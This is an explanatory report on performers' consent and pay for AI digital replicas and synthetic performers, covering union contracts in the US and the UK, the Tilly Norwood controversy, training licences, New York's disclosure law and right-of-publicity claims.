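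An agent can help a performer question how recordings will be used. One interviewee's agent asked a television client to confirm that it would not use the recordings for AI. The client would not confirm anything, so the interviewee and the agent turned the work down. But very few of the interviewees had an agent or direct links to publishers. The study interviewed 20 people, so it can show how consent goes wrong but not how often.

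Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, looked for the same kinds of harm on a much larger scale. They combined 569 incidents from an AI incident database and US fraud-reporting agencies, 1,067 reports from people in the United States (including voice actors, internet personalities, political figures and members of the public) and 2,221 Reddit discussions. From these they listed 82 risks, including harms to people's labour and commercial rights, and concluded that current law does least for people with few resources. The list mixes harms people had suffered with harms they expected, and people who report an incident are not a random sample, so the totals do not give a rate of misuse either.

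For union screen work, the 2026 contract partly fixes the audition problem. A producer may use an audition recording, including one the actor made at home, only for casting, and may not make it public without the performer's written consent. These limits don't protect a freelance narrator who sends a sample to an anonymous client.

In 2025 the voice-over artist Gayanne Potter objected that "Iona", an AI announcer on ScotRail's trains in Scotland, used her voice. She had made recordings in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a speech-technology company, and said she had understood that they were for accessibility and e-learning. ReadSpeaker replied that it had a contract with her. The dispute was over which uses she had agreed to. A clause listing the permitted uses would have settled whether they included railway announcements. The American statutes might not have settled this as easily, even if they had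 applied, because they cover a replica that does work the person "would otherwise have performed in person". A company could argue that it would never have hired a human to read each new announcement.

### Refusing together

A production can easily replace one actor who refuses to be scanned, but not a whole cast. In December 2025 the British union Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set to get adequate AI protections. Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV* reports that 99.6% of those who voted said yes. Screen Daily puts the number of eligible actors, stunt performers and dancers at 7,746, and IBC at 7,732, so a turnout of about 75% means that some 5,800 people voted. By comparison, 19% of SAG-AFTRA members voted on their 2026 contract.

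The ballot was only indicative, so it measured members' willingness to boycott but did not start a boycott. Equity said it would hold a statutory ballot, the formal vote on industrial action, if Pact refused to put the protections in its agreements. Pact then improved its offer. BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Equity was citing progress and returning to talks, while keeping open the threat of a formal ballot. The Canary (2026) credits the vote with the improved offer. The timing is consistent with that, and the threat to refuse scanning was well chosen, because a producer who has planned a scene around a replica can't easily shoot it without the scan.

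Equity had little to lose by pressing hard, because its existing agreement with Pact had no AI protections and British law has no general right to one's own image. In June 2026 the union won a smaller agreement for programmes that the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C commissions. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reports that the S4C agreement requires producers to get informed consent before they digitally recreate or reuse a performance.

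The Pact offer followed in November. It would require permission for each project and, Cedar News reports, bar the use of replicas during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use", wording nearly identical to the American rule. EconoTimes, citing the Guardian, adds that producers would have to pay for using replicas and limit access to people with a legitimate business need. The US contract has a matching limit on access.

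*Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) quotes Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, calling these "the best AI provisions in the business". His claim is hard to support on AI training. Equity had wanted producers to get informed consent before using performances or scans to train AI systems. The Canary reported earlier in the talks that Pact had not given adequate assurances on this, and the union told members in November that the offer contains no explicit protection. SAG-AFTRA's members can't refuse training use under their contract either, but their union gets notice of some licences.

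Equity's members had until noon on 30 November 2026 to vote on the offer. If they accepted it, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029, and Equity will be bargaining over AI again six months before the American contract expires.

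## Working out what a performer is owed

Under the Hollywood film and television contract, a producer who uses an actor's replica generally pays for the days the actor would have worked in person. If the replica appears in scenes that would have taken the actor three days to shoot, the producer owes three days' pay. The time spent scanning the actor and generating the scenes does not change this amount.

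The rule comes from SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), which also defines the types of replica. The Association of Talent Agents lists no change to the rule in 2026.

### Scans, estimated days and residuals

If a producer scans an actor on a day when she is already working, the scan counts as work time. If she has no other work that day, the producer owes her a full day at her usual daily rate, and never less than the union minimum for a day performer. A producer who picks the date to suit the actor's schedule can pay half her daily rate for a session of up to four hours. The producer owes nothing extra if the scan falls within a period he has already guaranteed to pay for.

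To price the replica's work, the producer must estimate in good faith, using "objective criteria", how many production days the actor would have needed to do it herself. For each estimated day, the actor gets her daily rate or the day performer minimum, whichever is higher, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Creation of a Digital Replica of Your Voice or Likeness*. An actor who earns $3,000 a day would get $6,000 for two estimated days.

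The estimate leaves out overtime, meal breaks, rest periods and intervening days, which are the gaps between an actor's scenes when the contract can require a producer to keep paying her. The memorandum does not require the producer to show the actor the calculation. If she thinks the estimate should have been seven days instead of four, the union can take the dispute to arbitration, but the producer has the schedules that would settle it.

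Replica work can also earn residuals, the further payments performers receive when a film is shown again or in a new market. The replica's performance must still be in the finished film, and the work must be of a kind that would have earned residuals if the actor had done it in person. Some formulas divide residuals according to each performer's time and salary, and under these the replica's work counts together with the actor's own, so it can increase the actor's share. Another formula uses fixed units, and an actor who appears in an episode only as a replica gets one unit, however many days of work the producer estimated.

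### One day of acting, one scan and four days of replica work

Suppose a producer hires an actor for one day on a feature film at the union minimum. The producer scans her on a different day, then uses the replica in scenes that would have taken her four more days to film. The Association of Talent Agents' *SAG-AFTRA Theatrical Wage Table* lists a day performer rate of $1,283 from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027. The producer owes her six days' pay, or $7,698.

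Now suppose the same actor has a "major role" in an episode of a one-hour network drama. This type of engagement is for larger guest parts and has one minimum payment for up to eight days' work. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) lists that minimum as $11,290. Her day of acting, the scan and the four replica days all fit within the eight days, so the producer owes nothing more for the replica.

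| | Day performer in a film | Major role in a one-hour episode |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in person, 1 day | $1,283 | Included |
| Scan on a separate day | $1,283 | Included |
| Replica work, 4 estimated days | $5,132 | $0 extra |
| Minimum total | $7,698 | $11,290 |

The television actor earns more than the film actor and has four days free, which she could spend on another job. But the producer pays no extra wages for more replica scenes until the eight days run out, so her pay gives the producer no reason to film her instead.

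In the film, the replica may cost more in wages than the actor would have. The weekly minimum for a film performer is $4,456, so a producer who could fit all five days of acting into one week would save $3,242 by hiring her for the week and skipping the scan. The replica would be cheaper if her scenes were spread out and the contract's rules kept her on the payroll for three weeks. She would then cost $13,368, while the replica estimate would still be four days.

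### When replica work earns nothing extra

Series regulars are in much the same position as the actor with the major role. If a regular could have done the replica's work within the time her contract already covers, the producer pays nothing more for it.

No extra payment is due for a replica in a scene that the actor also performed in person. In the memorandum's example, a producer films an actor in the front seat of a car and then uses a replica to move the actor to the back seat. The entertainment lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto gave Backstage the example of *An American Pickle* (2020), in which Seth Rogen plays both a grandfather and his grandson. If a replica had played one of them alongside the real Rogen, she said, he would have earned nothing extra. On that reading, a producer could use a replica for a second leading part in a scene at no extra cost, and another actor would lose the chance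 to play it.

The day-by-day rule does not apply to performers under "Schedule F", the contract's terms for highly paid actors. The memorandum also sets no minimum payment for using their replicas in other films. They can still negotiate a fee, because the producer needs their consent and must bargain separately for that use.

Some ordinary actors also lose pay under the exemption for very dangerous action and unrecognisable characters. If an actor's replica is masked for the whole film, these rules don't entitle the actor to residuals or to pay for the days the replica was used.

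### Background actors

The minimum pay for a background actor is $231 a day. If a producer scans him on a day when he has no other work, he gets one day's pay. He gets no pay based on estimated days when the producer puts his replica into another crowd scene in the same film. He has to rely instead on the rules that forbid producers from using replicas to avoid hiring him or to hire fewer background actors than required.

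An extra is owed much more if his replica gets a principal role. If the innkeeper's scenes in the earlier example would have taken two days to shoot, the producer owes the extra the principal performer's minimum for both days, or $2,566, in addition to the $231 for his day in the crowd. He is also entitled to residuals if those scenes stay in the film. This makes it expensive to use extras' replicas in supporting roles, though a producer can still use them to fill out the back of a ballroom at no extra charge.

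### Other productions and replicas made elsewhere

When a producer reuses an employment-based replica in a different film, the performer can bargain for any price above a minimum. The minimum is the day performer rate for a principal performer, plus residuals where they apply, and the background rate for an extra. If the new use is in a field with its own SAG-AFTRA contract, that contract's minimums apply instead.

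For an independently created replica, the 2026 minimum is also the day performer rate, plus residuals if a human would have earned them for the same performance. But the rule, as the Association of Talent Agents summarises it, doesn't multiply that rate by an estimate of days. Read literally, it sets the same $1,283 minimum for a replica with one line as for a replica that plays the lead. A well-known actor will ask for far more, but one who needs the money may not. If producers multiplied the rate by estimated days, as they already do for replicas of the actors they hire, the minimum would rise with the amount of work.

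The contract also sets no price for using performances to train AI. When a producer has to meet the union about a training licence, payment is one of the topics, but the performers may still be paid nothing.

### Commercials

A session fee pays a performer for making an advertisement, use fees pay for showing it, and holding fees keep it available between runs. Under the 2025 contract, a replica performance costs at least 1.5 times the session fee, plus the usual use and holding fees. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) explains that this minimum applies separately to each commercial. An advertiser who makes four commercials with one replica therefore owes at least the equivalent of six session fees, plus use and holding fees.

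The higher fee gives advertisers a reason to film the actor rather than use a replica, but not always a strong one. A replica can save the cost of a studio, a crew and a flight, which may be far more than the extra half a session fee. The extra charge does not apply to use fees, which are the same whether the advertiser uses a replica or films the actor. Under the agreement that SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with the advertisers' negotiators, use fees for a year on streaming platforms are at least $10,000.

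The agreement protects extras differently. An advertiser may fill out a crowd with non-union people only after it has hired 45 union extras for the day, and replicas do not count towards the 45.

The contract's use fees depend on someone noticing when an advertisement runs. The union and the advertisers agreed to recommend funding for an automated monitoring service. Crabtree-Ireland said when announcing the deal that it put "a price tag on digital replica use", according to SAG-AFTRA (2025).

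### Video games

SAG-AFTRA's video game performers went on strike in July 2024 against companies including Electronic Arts, Activision, Take-Two and Disney, with AI as a central issue. The union let members work for developers who signed separate agreements with AI terms, and after nine months these agreements covered more than 195 games. The union suspended the strike in June 2025 after reaching a tentative deal. Members approved the deal on 9 July with 95% in favour, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025) reports.

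Game companies pay for a voice replica by the number of lines they generate with it. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) puts the rate at one session fee for every 300 lines of about ten words each. A single sound, such as a monster's roar, also counts as a line. An actor whose replica voices a companion character with 1,500 lines would earn five session fees.

This suits games, where players may hear different dialogue depending on their choices, and it avoids guessing how long a person would have taken. Whether the replica is cheaper depends on how fast the actor works. An actor who records 200 lines in a session costs 50% more per line than her replica, while one who records 400 costs less per line.

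Game performers can also check how their pay was calculated. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it worked out the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Film actors get no such report under the memorandum. Adding one would take little extra work, since the producer already has to make the estimate.

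The games contract sets no minimum price for a replica that a company builds by typing a performer's name into an AI model, or from recordings such as a podcast interview, unless the replica generates speech live during play. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) predicts that more producers will turn to AI tools, partly for the potential savings. The film contract had a similar gap until the 2026 contract set a minimum, but the games contract runs until October 2028.

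### Buyouts, royalties and voice marketplaces

A buyout replaces future payments with one sum. Under SAG-AFTRA's (2024) agreement for independent companies that adapt foreign games into English, a company can pay an extra 50% of a session fee to reuse an actor's recording in later releases and downloadable content. The buyout covers only what the actor recorded, not new material from a replica.

That exclusion matters because a company that has bought an actor's old lines can only repeat them, while one that has bought unlimited use of her voice can generate any lines it wants without paying more. It therefore has an incentive to use the voice as much as possible, and the actor gets no share of the profits if the game becomes a hit.

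Under a royalty, the company pays the performer for each use. Suppose a company offers a narrator either a buyout of $3,000 or a royalty of $10 for every finished minute in her cloned voice. At 300 minutes, the two offers pay the same. If the company expects to make 2,000 minutes, the buyout saves it $17,000. If it makes only 50, the narrator is better off with the buyout. Royalties therefore suit a performer who expects heavy use and can wait for the money, and they work only if someone counts the minutes honestly.

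Voice marketplaces let customers license clones of many performers' voices. Under the games contract, if a performer has authorised a licensing platform to supply her replica, a game company can get it there without asking her for separate consent, and generally negotiates the fee with the platform. This can bring in work from clients who would never have held an audition. But a clone, unlike a human narrator with limited hours, can serve any number of customers at once, so one cheap voice can undercut many others. A minimum price would limit the undercutting, but the games contract does not set one for most of these deals.

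### Consent registries

An AI company can use a registry to find out whom to ask before there is any contract. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) reports that the actor Cate Blanchett launched the Human Consent Registry at the European Parliament in June 2026. The registry is free and comes from RSL Media, a nonprofit she co-founded.

People can mark a use as allowed, allowed with terms or prohibited. As Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) explains, the choices cover creative works, fictional characters and trademarks as well as a person's name, face, voice and movement. The registry turns these choices into signals that an AI system can check before it takes in or generates protected material.

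A registry makes it easier to find out what a performer wants, which helps a company that intends to pay. It does not set a fee, and because the standard is voluntary, a company that would rather not pay can choose not to check the registry. A prohibition recorded in the registry might still help a performer show that the company could easily have known her wishes.

### Whether equal pay removes the saving

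SAG-AFTRA argues that these prices will give studios less reason to replace people, because the replacements will cost as much. The Week's *Actors union and studios seal deal amid growing AI concerns* (2026) describes equal pay for AI recreations and synthetic performances as the union's main demand in the 2026 talks. If a producer has to pay the same for a scene with an actor or with her replica, the producer should choose the replica only when it does something the actor can't, such as appear thirty years younger.

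The main weakness of this argument is that an actor's wage is only part of what a day's filming costs. A producer who uses a replica instead may also save the cost of a location, a make-up artist and a hotel room. Making the replica costs money too, and a scene that needs many attempts can use up the saving. But union minimums rise by 3% a year until 2030, so if AI tools keep getting cheaper, equal pay will do less to protect jobs each year.

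The estimate adds to the producer's advantage, because the producer alone makes it and it leaves out waiting days and overtime. Equal pay also gives performers less on productions with low rates. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) lists a daily minimum of $257 for ultra-low-budget films. If a producer on such a film applied the same day-by-day rule, four days of replica work would cost $1,028.

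Even if performers were paid as much for a replica's work as for their own, the rule would protect only the person who was copied. A stunt double, a stand-in or a rival for the part gets nothing when a producer uses the star's replica instead. The rule still matters to the star, because without it a producer could hire her for a day, scan her and use the replica for the rest of the part without paying her any more.

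Of these models, the commercials contract gives employers the clearest reason to hire the performer instead of using a replica, because a replica always costs more in session fees. The film contract helps least when an actor's fee already covers the extra days, because the replica then adds nothing to the producer's wage bill.

### Jobs and earnings since 2023

Many of the warnings about lost work are forecasts. In 2023 the actor Erik Passoja told LAist that he expected people in entertainment to lose their jobs to AI, and was most worried about stunt performers and those who play non-human characters. The exemption for dangerous and masked scenes gives some support to his concern about these two groups, but it does not show how many of their jobs have been lost.

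SAG-AFTRA valued the 2025 commercials contract at $218.4 million in new earnings and benefit contributions over three years. This projection covers the whole deal, including ordinary pay rises, so it does not measure how much performers have earned from replicas or lost to them.

Comparing actors' earnings before and after 2023 would not isolate the effect of AI, because the writers' and actors' strikes stopped much of Hollywood's production that year and the games strike disrupted voice work in 2024 and 2025. A better study would follow similar performers over the same period and compare work that AI can easily replace, such as short narration jobs, with work it cannot. The usage reports that game companies now have to provide could supply part of the data, since they record which characters a replica was used for and how the company calculated the pay. They would not cover actors who were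 never offered work because a company used someone else's replica.

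## Casting an AI performer that no human plays

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated young woman whom the London production company Particle6 promotes as an actress. Particle6 says it copied nobody. If that is true, no individual actor could refuse consent or demand payment if a studio cast the character. When the Hollywood actors and studios met in 2026, Norwood was the example of a synthetic performer they had in mind.

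### Tilly Norwood

Eline van der Velden, a Dutch former actress, founded Particle6 in 2015 and opened its AI division, Xicoia, in 2025. Her team went through about 2,000 versions of the character Tilly Norwood, according to *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* (Cerrullo, 2026). Norwood first appeared in July 2025 in "AI Commissioner", a comedy sketch that the company made with ten AI tools and a ChatGPT script. Stuart Heritage of the Guardian called the sketch "relentlessly unfunny" and noticed that Norwood's teeth kept blurring into one white block. The same month, van der Velden said she wanted the character to be the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman.

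Few people outside the business paid attention to Norwood until 27 September 2025, when van der Velden told an industry event at the Zurich Film Festival that several talent agencies were considering representing the character. The trade publication Deadline reported this as fact. Melissa Barrera, Kiersey Clemons and Natasha Lyonne suggested that actors boycott any agency that signed Norwood, and two large agencies, Gersh and WME, said they would not. SAG-AFTRA said it did not consider Norwood an actor.

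Many critics feared job losses, and Particle6 had encouraged that fear by claiming that using Norwood could cut production costs by 90%. Mara Wilson asked why nobody had hired one of the real young women whose faces, she said, the company had blended together. Jameela Jamil objected to a teenage-looking figure that could not refuse a sex scene; the union contract's protections for nude scenes depend on an actor who can refuse.

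Briony Monroe, a Scottish actress, alleged that Particle6 had modelled Norwood on her face and mannerisms, and said she was consulting Equity. The company has said it designed the character from scratch. The musician Stella Hennen posted a side-by-side video and called Norwood her "doppelganger". Two women saw themselves in the same face, which suggests it may be a common type but doesn't rule out copying in either case. If a producer under the Hollywood contract had deliberately copied Monroe and viewers could recognise her, the character would be a replica and the producer would have needed her consent.

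Norwood has appeared in few works so far. In March 2026, Particle6 released a music video, "Take the Lead", with singing generated by the AI music service Suno. Particle6's website also lists an audition tape and keynote appearances from 2026, plus a short film and a feature in development. The feature, *Misaligned*, is a comedy in which Norwood plays an AI being that has no life of its own but can access other people's childhoods. Van der Velden presented the character in Zurich again in September 2026, according to The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland*.

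Journalists can also interview a chatbot version of Tilly Norwood. Jim Edwards of Fortune met it at a Lisbon technology conference and found it impressive in places and confidently nonsensical in others. *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies* (Edwards, 2026) explains that this version is a 15-page prompt that van der Velden refined over thousands of attempts and that works on any of the major language models. The chatbot told Edwards that it refuses roles that would replace real actors. This is dialogue from a character whose personality van der Velden wrote, and it doesn't bind anyone, including Particle6, the only party that can turn down a part.

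Van der Velden's defence of Tilly Norwood has changed. After the September 2025 row, she called Norwood a creative work and not a replacement for a human being. By late 2026, Particle6 was describing the character as "an awareness project", meant to show film-makers how far AI had come and to press for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure.

She also argues that the character creates work, according to CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*. Her claim has some support. The music video credits 18 people, including production designers, costume designers, editors and an actor, and Cerrullo reports that *Misaligned* will use directors, writers and editors as well as AI specialists. But the credits do not show how many people a conventional production would have hired, and most of these jobs are not in acting. A production that cut its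 costs by 90% would also probably employ fewer people than before.

### What Hollywood producers agreed to

Norwood is a British company's character, and the Hollywood contract binds only producers who have signed it. A studio that has signed would have to follow the contract's rules on synthetic performers if it wanted to cast Norwood or a similar character.

The 2023 rules were mostly procedural. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2023), a producer who used a synthetic performer in a human role that a performer would otherwise have filled had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" meant that a producer could bargain in good faith and still pay nothing. Producers did not have to justify using a synthetic performer.

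Before the 2026 talks, many people expected the union to ask for payment when a production used a synthetic performer. Under the proposal, known as the "Tilly tax", the production would have paid a union compensation fund as much as it would have paid a member for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the proposal had no chance of being accepted, because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios.

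Instead, SAG-AFTRA and the producers agreed on a set of commitments. Hazelton (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers*, quotes the union's account of the main two. The first is a "principle strongly favoring human performances". The second is a statement that producers "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a human would otherwise perform, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

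According to the Association of Talent Agents, the producer must show significant additional value over not only a human in front of the camera but also what a digital replica could do, and this second comparison makes the test considerably harder to pass.

Less welcome for actors, the same provision also lets replication count as human performance. A studio that uses an actress's replica in every scene instead of filming her can still say that it favours human performances. She has to consent, and the replica pay rules apply, but the crew members and fellow actors who would have worked with her on set get nothing from the principle.

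Producers also committed to what the agents' association calls "a strict notice and bargaining schedule", though its summary doesn't specify the number of days. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that he expects the process to take about a month, possibly including arbitration. Waiting a month is expensive for a production that has already booked a soundstage, which gives producers a reason to cast a human unless they badly want the synthetic performer.

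If a producer breaks any of these commitments, the union can take the case to arbitration, where damages can exceed what a human actor would have been paid. Suppose the role would have given an actor four days' work at the day performer rate of $1,283. If damages were limited to the actor's pay, breaking the rule would cost the producer $5,132, no more than hiring the actor. The published summaries give no formula for damages above that pay, so neither side can know the amount in advance.

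### Two invented productions

The producer of *Night Desk*, a newspaper drama, wants to use AI to generate a rival editor who appears in two episodes. The editor is an ordinary human character, and an actor would need six days to play her. The producer argues that a synthetic performer would save on travel, make-up and reshoots, and that the money could pay for a better finale.

A digital replica of a willing actor would offer most of the same advantages. It would save the same travel and make-up, and the producer could regenerate a scene just as easily. The synthetic performer's only added advantage is that the producer avoids paying an actor and getting their consent. The producer should lose, because if avoiding these steps counted as significant value to the film, every synthetic performer would pass and the principle favouring human performance would have no effect.

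*The Composite* is a harder case. In this film, police software assembles a suspect from the memories of several hundred witnesses. The figure looks human, but its face keeps changing throughout each scene, and it speaks in a generated voice. The producer might first argue that this is not a human role, since the character is software. The union would reply that the figure passes for a human and that actors often play machines.

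The producer can argue that the synthetic performer adds value because no actor has this face and a replica of one person would spoil the idea that nobody is there. The union would suggest that an actor supply the voice and expressions while software changes the face. That would give someone a job, and the figure would no longer be a synthetic performer because a human voiced it. Arbitrators will not want to make many artistic judgements, such as whether this change would make the film worse. The producer has a decent chance of winning, but might hire the actor anyway to avoid losing a month.

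*Misaligned* has a similar premise, since Norwood plays an AI in it. If arguments like this one often succeed, studios will have a reason to commission more scripts about AI characters.

### Whether the test can hold

Critics inside the union say the phrase is too vague and that studios will test its limits, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026). Insiders told TheWrap that the two sides did not agree on a definition. "Value" could mean a better story, a larger audience or a smaller budget, and "significant" has no defined threshold.

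The words "do not intend" are a second weakness, because a statement of what producers intend in 2026 may not be a promise about what they will do in 2029. A studio could say that it had no such intention when it signed but later changed its mind. TheWrap reports that the statement is part of a memorandum of understanding, a label that parties sometimes use for commitments weaker than contract terms.

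The enforcement clause answers much of this objection. According to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, the union may arbitrate if a producer violates "any of the foregoing", which includes the statement of intention, and producers "must demonstrate" the additional value. Because producers can violate the statement and must demonstrate the value, it does more than describe their state of mind. A studio's lawyers could still dispute this, and no published arbitration ruling has settled it.

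The union's main reply is that the replica comparison leaves very few cases, because producers will rarely find something only a synthetic can do. This argument is persuasive for ordinary roles like the editor in *Night Desk* and should get stronger as replicas improve.

This argument is less persuasive when the studio's reason for using a synthetic performer is to own the character. A studio that invents a popular character can use it in sequels, games and advertisements for decades without renegotiating with a star. It can't do this with a replica, because the actor can refuse each new production. But the contract requires value "to the motion picture", and owning a character for the long term benefits the studio, not the film that introduced it. If the contract is read that way, the union wins these cases too, and it should argue for that reading in the first dispute.

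Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that companies are uncertain about the rules too, and that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". A cautious studio may well avoid being the test case, but a company that wants to establish synthetic performers could accept losing one arbitration to learn what the rules allow. Ivy Kagen Bierman, who chairs the entertainment practice at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that disputes over real projects could help bring about firmer language in the next contract.

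A Tilly tax would have been easier to apply, because the producer would have paid what a member would have earned. But it would also have let studios use synthetic performers without explaining why, and a studio saving money on sets and crew might have paid it gladly. TheWrap writes that the tax will deter their use in commercials. Film and television must rely on the untested standard until mid-2030, and RedShark News points out that the union can't strike over AI before then.

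The exemption for figures with a human voice is a bigger loophole than the undefined phrase "significant value", because a studio that uses the exemption never has to argue about significant value.

### Training on recorded performances

Mara Wilson's objection to blended faces still applies even if Norwood doesn't look like any particular person, because a video generator has to learn how people look when they laugh or lie from examples of real people.

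In a common training method, software adds random noise to a clip from existing footage, and the model predicts the clean version. The software measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats this with a huge number of clips. The trained model can then produce new footage from pure noise and a written description. An actress who cried in one of those clips helped train the model to reproduce how eyelids and lips move in grief, but her contribution is usually mixed with so many others that nobody could find it in the result.

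The replica rules cannot deal with performers whose work only helped train a general model, because the rules mostly depend on a particular person being identifiable. Voice actors who say that a company cloned them, as in the American lawsuit *Lehrman v. Lovo*, can play the clone to a judge, but performers whose work was only training data have no comparable evidence.

In 2023 the studios promised the union little more than regular meetings about generative AI, where it could raise payment for training. The 2026 duty to notify the union of training licences is more concrete, but it doesn't cover in-house training. It applies only when the AI company pays the producer, so trading footage for early access to a tool might not count. It also covers only licences, so it doesn't apply when a company takes films from the internet without permission.

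Any meeting about a licence is also subject to confidentiality agreements, according to the Association of Talent Agents. The writers did no better in their 2026 deal. According to RedShark News, the studios agreed to notify the Writers Guild of licences and hold regular meetings, but did not agree to pay writers for scripts used to train a model.

Performers in commercials have a stronger right under their 2025 contract, which requires an advertiser to get a performer's consent before using the performance to train generative AI. Consent is easier to arrange for a commercial, which may have three actors, than for a studio's back catalogue, which has many thousands, some of them dead and others impossible to trace. That difficulty is a good reason to let the union negotiate a collective payment for old films, but it is a weaker reason not to ask the cast of a new film, who are already signing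 contracts.

Even a collective payment might be small. Suppose a studio licenses 1,000 films for $10 million and gives half to the performers. If each film has 50 credited performers, the average share is $100. That would acknowledge the performers' contribution, but it wouldn't replace a lost career. The union would also have to decide whether to divide the money by screen time, by original salary or equally, and a leading actor would presumably want more than someone with one line.

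AI companies say they do not need permission to train models on copyrighted material. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI argued that the fair-use doctrine in American copyright law protects this training, and that restricting it would give China an advantage. The companies also argue more broadly that a model learns general patterns from works instead of storing and reselling them, much as a young actor learns by watching old films.

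The argument that training AI on existing works is fair use has some support in court. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, though keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. But that case concerned books, not performances, and a month earlier the US Copyright Office had concluded that some commercial training goes beyond fair use, especially when the output competes with the works used in training. A synthetic actress trained on real actresses' performances would compete with them fairly directly.

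The comparison with a young actor is also weaker than it looks, because a model can supply every production at once. An actor who has studied a thousand films still takes one job at a time, joins the same union as everyone else and eventually retires. This difference does not make training unlawful, but it explains why performers who never minded a younger colleague imitating them object to the software.

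Copyright helps performers only indirectly, even where it applies, because the studio usually owns the film. If an AI company loses in court or buys a licence, the money goes to the studio first, and the actors get only what their contract gives them. The film contract entitles them only to a discussion.

### Audiences and advertising

Van der Velden has argued that audiences care more about a film's story than about whether its actors are real. The available figures are only a crude test of this. "AI Commissioner" had more than 700,000 views on YouTube by early October 2025, but the controversy was then at its height and many people were watching out of curiosity. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose music was AI-generated, reached a million plays on Spotify before listeners found out. This shows that people will listen to synthetic performers without knowing it, but not how many would pay to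 see a film if they knew its star was synthetic.

New York requires anyone who produces or creates an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

The statute's definition is broader than the one in the union's film contract. It covers figures made with any "software algorithm" as well as generative AI, and it does not require an artificial voice. Hiring a human to voice a generated figure is the easiest way around the contract, but an advertiser who does this for a generated shopper must still disclose that the shopper is synthetic.

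Audio advertisements need no disclosure, nor do advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. A trailer or poster for a film, television programme or game is also exempt if it uses the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself, so a trailer for *Misaligned* could show Norwood without a label. The broadcaster or website that carries an advertisement is not liable.

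The fines are low for a national campaign. An advertiser who secretly replaced a union actor could save ten times the first fine on a year's streaming use fees alone. Reputable brands will probably comply anyway, because being caught would be embarrassing. The actual knowledge requirement could be a problem with less careful brands, since a company that buys finished footage from an agency has little incentive to ask how the agency made it.

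The commercials contract between SAG-AFTRA and the advertisers bars anyone from using "digital doubles", meaning computer-generated images or voices of a performer, to evade the contract. The phrase "of a performer" fits a replica but does not obviously fit a face that belongs to no one. The New York law is therefore more useful to viewers who want to know whether the person in an advertisement exists.

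Crabtree-Ireland told a labour conference in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" of regulating AI (Fortune, 2026). He has a good case on synthetic performers in film. But the state's law on disclosure in advertising also covers advertisers who never hire union actors, which a union contract could not do.

### Awards

In April 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which gives the Oscars, announced that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination. Voters were to consider how central a human was to the creative authorship. This left it unclear whether a synthetic performer was eligible for a nomination.

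In May 2026, the Academy set rules for the next Oscars that limit the acting categories to roles that appear in a film's legal billing and that humans demonstrably performed with their consent. Norwood therefore cannot be nominated for *Misaligned*. The film could still compete in other categories if it met their rules, because the Academy did not ban films for using AI.

The consent requirement would also exclude an unauthorised replica of a real star. An actor who gives a full performance and then has software make her look younger has plainly performed the role. But if she acted for two days and her authorised replica did the other twenty, the Academy would have to decide how much of a role a human must perform. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the producers would have to supply the evidence.

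## Judging whether an unauthorised imitation breaks US law

An American performer whose imitator has not signed a union contract usually has to sue under the right of publicity, which most states recognise in some form. A court has up to five questions to answer:

1. Which state's law applies?
2. Can people identify the person?
3. Did the defendant use the person's identity in a way the law covers, such as advertising?
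4. Did the person consent to that use?
5. Does the First Amendment, which protects free speech, protect the use anyway?

Courts don't always take these questions in order. California lets defendants ask for early dismissal of lawsuits that target speech, so a film studio sued there will often start with the last one.

### Three claims that people confuse

Performers who bring a publicity claim often add federal claims for copyright infringement and for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law.

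| | Right of publicity | False endorsement | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | State statutes and court decisions | Federal Lanham Act | Federal Copyright Act |
| What the claimant must show | Use of their identity without consent | Buyers are likely to think they endorse the product or have ties to it | Copying of a protected work, such as a recording or film |
| Does it cover a sound-alike? | In some states | Yes, if it misleads buyers | No |
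| Who usually has the claim | The performer | The performer | Often the studio or record company |

Suppose a drinks company takes one line of an actress's dialogue from a film and uses a voice clone to add a second line praising the drink. The studio has a copyright claim over the first line. The actress has a publicity claim over the second, and a false endorsement claim if viewers would think she had agreed to recommend the drink.

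### Baseball cards and a human cannonball

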